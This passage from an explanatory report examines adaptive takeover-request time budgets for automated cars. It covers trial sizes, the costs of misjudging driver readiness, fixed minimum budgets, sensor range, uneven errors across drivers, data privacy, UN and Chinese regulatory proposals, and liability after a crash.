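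Mostafavi and colleagues cite another candidate, a 2025 paper by Lu and colleagues about sensor gloves that recognise what a driver's hands are doing so that the car can adjust the takeover time. They use it as evidence that fixed budgets can't cope with changing situations, but don't report its results. Gloves could work well in a simulator, but few drivers seem likely to wear them to watch a film on the motorway.

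### What a decisive trial would need

Comparing an adaptive budget with a fixed 7 seconds would not show whether adapting the budget helps, because the adaptive budget would usually be longer and any benefit could come from the extra time. A better trial would have three groups. Each driver in the first group would get the budget that the car calculates for them, everyone in the second would get a fixed budget equal to the first group's average, and each driver in the third would get a budget that the car calculated for someone else. The first and third groups would then have the same mix of long and short budgets, but only the first group's budgets would be matched to the drivers.

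The car would have to make its predictions before the request, using sensors it could realistically carry, and for drivers whose data had not been used to train the model. Drivers should also perform different manoeuvres, including some that require waiting for a gap in traffic. Results from each driver's first takeover should be reported separately, because owners may make very few takeovers and practice affects performance so much.

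The required trial size depends on how accurate the predictions are. The table below uses the illustrative takeover times from earlier, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. It assumes that the driver needs 3 seconds for the manoeuvre and that the adaptive car adds 6 seconds to its predicted median. The last column shows how many independent takeovers each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

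| Variation explained by the prediction | Average budget | Drivers short of time, adaptive | Drivers short of time, fixed at the same average | Takeovers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 8.5 s | 4.8% | 5.6% | About 13,000 |
| 50% | 8.7 s | 2.2% | 5.1% | About 630 |

With good predictions, adapting the budget more than halves the share of drivers who run out of time, without increasing the average budget. This is a worthwhile benefit that a large simulator study could detect. With predictions as weak as those from Delft, the share falls by less than one percentage point, and a trial would need about 13,000 takeovers in each group to detect the difference, compared with 513 in the entire Delft experiment.

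A null result from a small trial would therefore prove very little, and researchers would be much more likely to find out whether the budgets work if they improved the predictions first. Crashes are too rare to be the main measure, so researchers would have to count earlier signs of trouble, such as very hard braking, lane changes without a mirror check, and cars stopping themselves. They should report these for the slowest tenth of drivers as well as for everyone, because adaptive budgets are meant to help people who would otherwise have too little time.

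## What can go wrong when the budget adapts?

A car that adapts the time budget can misjudge the driver and give less time to someone who needs more. It also needs earlier notice of the limit, more information about the driver, and approval for a budget that changes from one request to the next. Physics and existing experiments show that some of these problems are real, but others are still supported only by argument because almost nobody has driven with a budget fitted to them.

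### A driver wrongly judged ready

Suppose a car gives drivers 8 seconds to take over if they look attentive and 12 seconds if they look absorbed in something else. It is travelling at 100 km/h towards a blocked lane, and the driver will brake to a stop.

| Driver | Car's judgement | Budget | Takeover time | Takeover buffer | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | Right | 12 s | 5.5 s | 6.5 s | 2.1 m/s² |
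| Absorbed | Wrong | 8 s | 5.5 s | 2.5 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| Attentive | Right | 8 s | 2.0 s | 6.0 s | 2.3 m/s² |
| Attentive | Wrong | 12 s | 2.0 s | 10.0 s | 1.4 m/s² |

In both cases, the budget is wrong by four seconds. The attentive driver loses about 111 m of automated driving, while the absorbed driver has to make an emergency stop. A car that follows UN Regulation 157 would start braking automatically just before the absorbed driver did, so it would probably stop hard rather than crash, unless the driver swerved into an occupied lane.

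Because the two errors differ so much in cost, the car should not aim for the right budget on average. If a second too few costs *k* times as much as a second too many, the cheapest budget is long enough for this share of takeovers:

**share to cover = *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)**

If *k* is 99, the budget should be long enough for 99% of takeovers. This rule is rough because each additional second of shortage doesn't add the same amount of harm, and because someone has to choose *k*.

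Tanshi and Söffker's second test shows that shortened budgets can do harm. But those budgets were too short for drivers in general, so the test can't show how often a working system would misjudge individuals.

The errors in an adaptive budget depend partly on how many drivers are unready. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 drivers are unready when the request comes, and the monitoring system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It misses 10 unready drivers and wrongly classifies 90 ready ones as unready. As a result, 180 drivers get a longer budget, and half of them don't need it.

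Two measures describe this second error. Specificity is the share of ready drivers whom the monitoring correctly classifies as ready (90% here), and positive predictive value is the share of drivers classified as unready who are in fact unready (50%). In UN discussions of drowsiness warnings, the suppliers' association CLEPA sees no need to add either measure, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That is defensible for a warning, because a false alarm may only annoy the driver briefly, but both measures would matter much more if the same detector set time budgets.

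#### A minimum that adaptation can only lengthen

The simplest protection is a fixed minimum:

**budget = the larger of the minimum and (predicted takeover time + allowance)**

The next table shows the effect of this by adding a third rule to the earlier comparison of adaptive and fixed budgets. The takeover times, 3-second manoeuvre and 6-second allowance are the same as before, and the prediction explains half the variation.

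| Rule | Average budget | Drivers short of time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8.7 s | 8.7 s | 5.1% |
| Adaptive, shorter or longer | 8.7 s | 2.2% |
| Adaptive, never below 8.7 s | 9.0 s | 2.0% |

The minimum adds less than half a second to the average budget, or about 10 m of travel at 100 km/h. It barely reduces the share of drivers who have too little time, because these figures assume that the predictions are sound. A fixed budget of 9.0 seconds would still give about 4% of drivers too little time, so adaptation keeps most of its benefit even when it can only add time.

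The minimum matters more when a prediction is badly wrong. Suppose a driver typically needs 4 seconds, but the car predicts 1.5. Without the minimum, the car gives 7.5 seconds, and the driver runs out of time in 37% of cases. The minimum lowers this to 16%, while a correct prediction would have lowered it to about 6%.

The lost efficiency is trivial at a motorway exit. When an object may clear before the car reaches it, the minimum time budget also means that some quick drivers get requests that waiting longer might have avoided. A designer could reasonably accept that, because current models predict individual takeover times poorly.

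A longer takeover buffer also leaves room for prediction errors, as Liang and colleagues note in their review, but it makes the adaptive budget more like a long fixed one.

#### Checking again after the request

The car can also check for its mistake while the driver is responding. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes to Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the car would count a driver as "suitably engaged" only if the driver was in a position to operate the controls and had responded appropriately. The gaze check could also cover several relevant areas, such as the mirrors and windscreen.

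The car would gradually reduce its control as the driver took over, and could increase it again if the car began to respond unsafely. If the driver was still not engaged when the time ran out, the car would end the handover and bring itself to a safe condition. These checks would make a wrong prediction less dangerous if the car still had enough road to stop. However, they are proposals, and a driver can pass a gaze check without understanding the traffic.

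### When the car can't see far enough

A budget of 14 seconds at 130 km/h requires the car to know about the limit 506 m ahead. If it recognises the limit later, it has to drive more slowly to give the same budget. The highest speed that allows a given budget is

**speed in km/h = 3.6 × recognition distance in metres ÷ budget in seconds**

| Distance at which the car recognises the limit | Highest speed for 10 s | Highest speed for 14 s |
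|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 72 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 300 m | 108 km/h | 77 km/h |
| 500 m | 180 km/h | 129 km/h |

Recognition distance is usually shorter than the range on a sensor's data sheet. A radar may detect a reflection well before the software can tell a stopped car from a bridge or a sign. A bend or a lorry can block the view altogether, and rain and fog can shorten the distance.

The table suggests that a car could also adapt its speed. If it estimates that a driver watching a film needs 14 seconds to take over, it could drive more slowly while the film runs, so that an unexpected obstacle would still leave enough time. Few buyers would want this, and driving at 77 km/h among faster traffic creates other risks.

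#### Maps and messages

A map gives the car several kilometres' notice of an exit or the end of the permitted road, but only for features that somebody has recorded, so it misses roadworks that began after its last update. A November 2026 draft of the UN guidance on the new regulations would expressly allow cars to combine sensor readings with map data, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

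Messages from other vehicles can warn a car about an obstacle beyond a bend, but only if one of those vehicles has reported it. Suppose 10% of cars can report obstacles, independently of one another. The chance that at least one car has reported a fallen load is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, after five cars have passed it, and 88% after twenty. The first few drivers to arrive are therefore the least likely to get a message.

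China's industry ministry released a standard for such direct warnings for final review in November 2026, according to the same guide. It is a recommended standard, and the notice does not require carmakers to install the equipment.

#### Slowing down to gain time

If the car can't detect the limit earlier, it can approach more slowly. With 300 m left at 130 km/h, it has 8.3 seconds. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to 80 km/h and then holds that speed, it has 11.3 seconds. The general formula, with speeds in metres per second, is

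**time available = *D*/*v*₁ − (*v*₀ − *v*₁)²/(2*a* × *v*₁)**

Here *D* is the distance left, *v*₀ the initial speed, *v*₁ the lower speed and *a* the deceleration. The formula applies if the car reaches the lower speed before the limit.

The benefit is greater than the three extra seconds alone, because the car also needs less road to stop. In this example, it reaches 80 km/h after 6.9 seconds with about 97 m left. A driver who takes over then can stop by braking at 2.5 m/s². Had the car stayed at 130 km/h, only 49 m would remain, and stopping would require about 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

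Gentle braking also gives the traffic behind time to react. A car following 1.5 seconds back starts with a gap of 54 m. If its driver failed to react for the whole 6.9 seconds, the gap would shrink by about 48 m, to an uncomfortable 6 m or so. Most drivers would respond much sooner. The larger drawback is that the automated vehicle slows for objects that turn out to be harmless.

Automatic braking during a takeover request gives the driver more time, but its effect on how drivers perform is less certain. In Gold's test, the extra time did not clearly improve steering or reduce crashes.

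#### Events that leave no time at all

Some events leave no time to adapt the budget, such as when another driver cuts in a few metres ahead or an essential unit in the car loses power. For this reason, Liang and colleagues restrict the Delft rule to situations that aren't urgent. They argue that in a sudden cut-in, the car should immediately issue a request or take evasive action.

A car could still use predicted takeover time to determine whether to issue a takeover request. If 5 seconds remain and the driver probably needs 4 to take over and 3 to change lanes, a request is likely to produce a late swerve. The October 2026 proposals would require the car to bring itself to a safe condition when there is too little time for a handover. China's 2024 standard already has a similar rule for events that a manufacturer declares in advance. An adaptive car could apply such a rule to each driver,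 but if it wrongly judged a driver ready, it would issue a request when it should have stopped.

### Predictions that change the driver

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a budget based on a driver's takeover time also changes that time. Suppose a driver takes 3 seconds with a 7-second budget, and each extra second of budget adds 0.27 seconds, the rate McDonald and colleagues estimated. The car aims for a 6-second buffer and updates its prediction after each takeover.

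| Takeover | Predicted takeover time | Budget | Actual takeover time | Actual buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.00 s | 9.00 s | 3.54 s | 5.46 s |
| Second | 3.54 s | 9.54 s | 3.69 s | 5.85 s |
| Third | 3.69 s | 9.69 s | 3.73 s | 5.96 s |
| Eventually | 3.74 s | 9.74 s | 3.74 s | 6.00 s |

The first buffer is half a second shorter than planned, and later ones approach the target. If drivers used half of each extra second instead, the budget would settle at 11 seconds. It would grow without limit only if they used all of every extra second. This feedback is therefore a minor problem when the car lengthens budgets, and designers can allow for it by including the budget as an input to the model.

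Learning from the results is harder because the car's judgement of a driver produces data that seem to support it, whether or not it was right. Suppose the car wrongly judges a distracted driver ready and gives 6 seconds. The driver sees the obstacle, grabs the wheel after 2 seconds and swerves. If the car learns only from takeover time, it records a fast response, which seems to confirm the short budget. A driver who gets 15 seconds and responds slowly seems to confirm the long one.

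The same problem would affect data from a whole fleet. Once cars give long budgets mainly to drivers who look unready, an engineer can no longer easily tell whether those drivers are slow because of their condition or because of the extra time. One solution is to add a random zero to two seconds to some requests when the car has time to spare. Drivers in the same condition would then have different budgets, and none would get less time than the car had planned. The car should also learn from how well the takeover went, because if it learned only from speed, it would count a rushed, panicked takeover as a success.

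In their review, Liang and colleagues recommend testing budgets from very short to excessively long, scaled to the takeover times from earlier studies. They suggest using realistic simulators because the shortest budgets would be dangerous on a road. Such data would let a model separate the effect of the budget from the driver's own speed.

Experiments have shown that drivers adjust to the time they get, but they haven't shown that this makes an adaptive system unsafe. Judging by the figures above, a designer could allow for the average effect. Drivers who can't speed up, for instance because they are sleepy, need separate attention, since a model of average behaviour would predict that they speed up when the budget shrinks.

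### A request that never comes at the same time twice

A driver who always gets the same response period can learn how long it lasts. If the period varies, the driver may expect more time than a request allows. Suppose a driver is used to 12-second budgets and takes over in 4.35 seconds, as the 0.27 rate would predict. If the next request allows only 7 seconds and the driver responds at the same pace, 2.65 seconds remain, instead of the 4 that would remain if the driver adjusted to the shorter budget. Stopping from 100 km/h then requires a deceleration of 5.2 m/s² instead of 3.5.

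This argument depends on habit, but a driver who looks up and sees a crash would probably hurry anyway. The danger is greater when the driver cannot see the reason for the request, such as a failing sensor.

The existing experiments provide little evidence about the effects of consistency. Tan and Zhang varied the budget for every participant, so they had no group with a constant budget. Their participants also responded by pressing a key at home, which gave them little reason to distrust the car. Tanshi and Söffker's varying budgets were shorter than their constant one, so we can't attribute the worse results to the variation.

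The car could tell drivers how much time they have. Drivers on Pipkorn and colleagues' test track seemed to follow the countdown they were shown, so a countdown might let drivers use a varying budget without learning it first. It could also slow people down, as the experiment with a 60-second countdown suggests, and the car would have to update it after braking or a new sensor reading.

Liang and colleagues recommend that cars present time budgets as uncertain estimates and make their own limitations clear. This is honest, but a driver who has just looked up from a film can't do much with a margin of error. The car could explain the uncertainty beforehand and give a plain instruction during the request.

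Keeping part of the sequence constant would also help. The car could always wait at least 10 seconds before stopping itself and use the same sounds in the same order, adapting only how early it gives notice. Another of the October 2026 proposals would make this easier for planned events, because under it an advance notice telling the driver to prepare doesn't start the formal handover. A sleepy driver could get that notice two minutes before an exit and an alert one 30 seconds before, and both would then get the same request.

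A fixed time budget is also easier to teach than an adaptive one. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that a car's ability to drive doesn't ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it. China's draft traffic law would require manufacturers or importers to train owners and supply manuals and videos. A short video has room for "You always have at least 10 seconds" but not for a list of the conditions that might change the figure.

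Liang and colleagues also worry that overly generous budgets could make drivers complacent and less able to act as a fallback. This is an ethical concern, not an experimental result. Testing it would take months of ordinary use, because complacency depends on what drivers come to expect.

### Errors that fall on some people more than others

Software that judges readiness from a driver's face and body can work better for some people than for others. Sunglasses hide the eyes. Naturally narrow eyes may look half closed, and someone with a stiff neck may check the mirrors with little head movement. A tall or large driver can block a camera's view of the hands. If the training data contain few people like the driver, the software may not have learned to interpret what it detects.

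A low overall miss rate can hide a much higher rate in one group of drivers. In an invented example, a system misses 5% of unready drivers in a group that makes up 90% of users, and 20% in the remaining 10%. Its overall miss rate is 6.5%, although unready drivers in the smaller group are four times as likely to be missed. The prediction errors reported for takeover models are generally averages across drivers, so they don't show whether real gaps are this large.

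Testing would require a lot of data. If a system misses none of *n* unready drivers, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 unready drivers with no misses, and about 300 more for each group the manufacturer wants to check.

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed non-binding guidance on who should take part in such tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposal, participants should reflect the behaviour, skills and characteristics of likely users, and should not all be engineers. Manufacturers should also explain how they chose the number of participants.

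The budget rule can also treat drivers unequally. Liang and colleagues mention that, in their earlier work, women rated their time as more sufficient than men did under identical conditions. A car that set buffers from stated preferences might therefore give women less time, even though a driver can feel comfortable with a budget that is too short to be safe. Mostafavi and colleagues' method would compare drivers partly by age and gender, so two people in the same condition could get different budgets because of those traits.

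A fixed minimum limits the harm to drivers the system misjudges. The system can also add time when it is uncertain about a driver's state. If the camera can't detect a driver's eyes through sunglasses, the system should allow more time. The driver might lose a little automated driving, but would not be rushed into a takeover because the camera failed.

#### What the car learns about its driver

An adaptive budget works better if the car has data on what the driver is holding, how tired they seem and how they handled earlier requests, whereas a fixed budget needs only a check that somebody is available. Over several months, that data could reveal sleep problems, illness or who was in the car on a particular night. An insurer, an employer or a suspicious partner might want it.

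Much of this data doesn't need to leave the car. The software can estimate readiness from a few seconds of video, keep the estimate and delete the images. A shared car should keep separate records for each driver, or none, because one person's takeovers predict another's poorly.

Data protection already affects what people can see in cars' records. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a rule requiring the car's display to show when the automation was switched on and off, but access to the exact times is subject to data protection limits. China is consulting until 19 December 2026 on a mandatory vehicle-data standard that covers necessary personal information and exceptions to individual consent, with a proposed start date of July 2028.

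However, deleting the data can hinder a crash investigation. An investigator may need to know why the car judged the driver ready, and the video could be the only independent evidence. One compromise is to overwrite the data continuously and keep the last minute only after a crash, a failed takeover or very hard braking.

### Approving a number that varies

An inspector can check a fixed minimum with a stopwatch, but has no single figure to check when the budget depends on the driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the newer UN rules centre on a safety case, so they may suit an adaptive budget better. A safety case is a manufacturer's documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in its intended conditions.

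Japan's representative told the UN forum for vehicle rules that the new texts rely more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore defend a method for calculating budgets instead of a single number.

Before UN Regulation No. 185 can take effect, the countries in the underlying agreement have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

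Carmakers and consumer advocates find the draft global regulation vague. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that it sets no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Consumer Reports (2026) says that comparing a system with a "competent and careful human driver" is not enough without objective criteria.

Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, because otherwise the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance wants to keep the American system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and argues that outside reviewers make subjective judgements too. For adaptive budgets, the case for independent checks seems stronger, because a manufacturer that overestimates its customers' readiness can offer more automated driving, and an outsider can't detect the error by looking at the car.

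#### Tests that would still work

Some parts of an adaptive budget are easy to test. An inspector can try to make the car give less time than its declared minimum. They can also show the monitoring system the same person watching the road, reading, holding a phone and closing their eyes. The budget should never get shorter as the person becomes less ready. This test works even if people disagree about the ideal number of seconds.

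Checking whether the budgets are long enough requires tests with human drivers. About 300 takeovers without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1% run short of time, and 3,000 would support a claim of fewer than 0.1%. The manufacturer would need separate results for traffic, fatigue and handheld devices, because an average over easy conditions would not be enough.

One April 2026 proposal encouraged calculating the number of participants, but another removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) instead encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios.

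Monitoring cars in service could find errors that these tests miss. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has examined earlier signs of danger in an American driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Authorities could use similar measures to compare takeovers with short and long budgets, although the data came from ordinary driving, not handovers.

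A flaw in the prediction software would affect every car that runs it. A faulty update could cause wrong predictions for the same kind of driver thousands of times before anyone noticed. The Commission has also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet. For cars with adaptive budgets, that plan could simply be to switch them all back to a long fixed budget.

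### Who answers for a short budget?

To reconstruct the car's decision after a crash, an investigator would need a record of when the car first detected the system limit, when it made the request, how much time it gave, how ready it judged the driver to be and which software version it used. The log should also show when the driver acted and when the automation disengaged. With only the times of the request and the crash, an investigator couldn't tell whether the car had misjudged the driver's readiness or the obstacle had appeared too late.

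The recording rules don't yet clearly cover all of this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposed change to the global regulation would require images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the event is the crash, the images would not cover a takeover request made 10 seconds earlier. The Netherlands has proposed that a new UN group draft requirements for crash recorders in automated vehicles, and the group's first meeting was due on 30 November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

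Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the car asked the driver to intervene or began to stop itself, and how far the car had been driven with the automation on, because a count of crashes means little without that distance. For an adaptive system, authorities would also need the number of takeover requests at each budget length. Ten crashes after short budgets might be alarming if the system had made 1,000 such requests, but not if it had made 10 million.

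Even a complete log may not show who was at fault. Liang and colleagues point out that a short budget can reflect a bad design, an unprepared driver or both. They add that if a driver crashes after a long budget, the manufacturer can blame the driver for responding too slowly, and the driver can answer that the car's routinely long budgets encouraged complacency.

Under China's draft traffic law, a car counts as an ordinary vehicle when its automation is not active. Suppose the car underestimates how much time a driver needs and gives 7 seconds instead of 12. The driver takes the wheel after 5.5 seconds, the automation switches off, and the car crashes 1.5 seconds later. The car would count as an ordinary vehicle with a human driving at the moment of impact, even though the automation had given the driver too little time.

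The victim could still argue that the budget calculation was defective. Guidance issued by China's Supreme People's Court in September 2026 preserves claims against manufacturers and sellers when a vehicle defect causes a crash. It also lets claimants pursue both the driver and the manufacturer when a defect and the driver's fault combine. This provision explicitly covers only cars with driver assistance, so the position for Level 3 cars is less clear.

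The FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. That principle is hard to apply during a gradual handover, when the car and driver may both be steering. The October 2026 proposals would make such handovers standard, so the log would have to record how much control the car and the driver each had at every moment.

An adaptive system can also create evidence against its manufacturer. If the log shows that the car estimated the driver would need 12 seconds but made the request with 7 left, a court will ask why it made the request at all. A car with a fixed budget records no such estimate, and its manufacturer can cite the legal minimum. This gives companies a reason to avoid adaptive budgets even if they turn out to be safer. Regulators could weaken this incentive by treating a documented, independently checked method for setting the budget as evidence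 of reasonable care, while keeping manufacturers liable for failures of the method that they should have foreseen.
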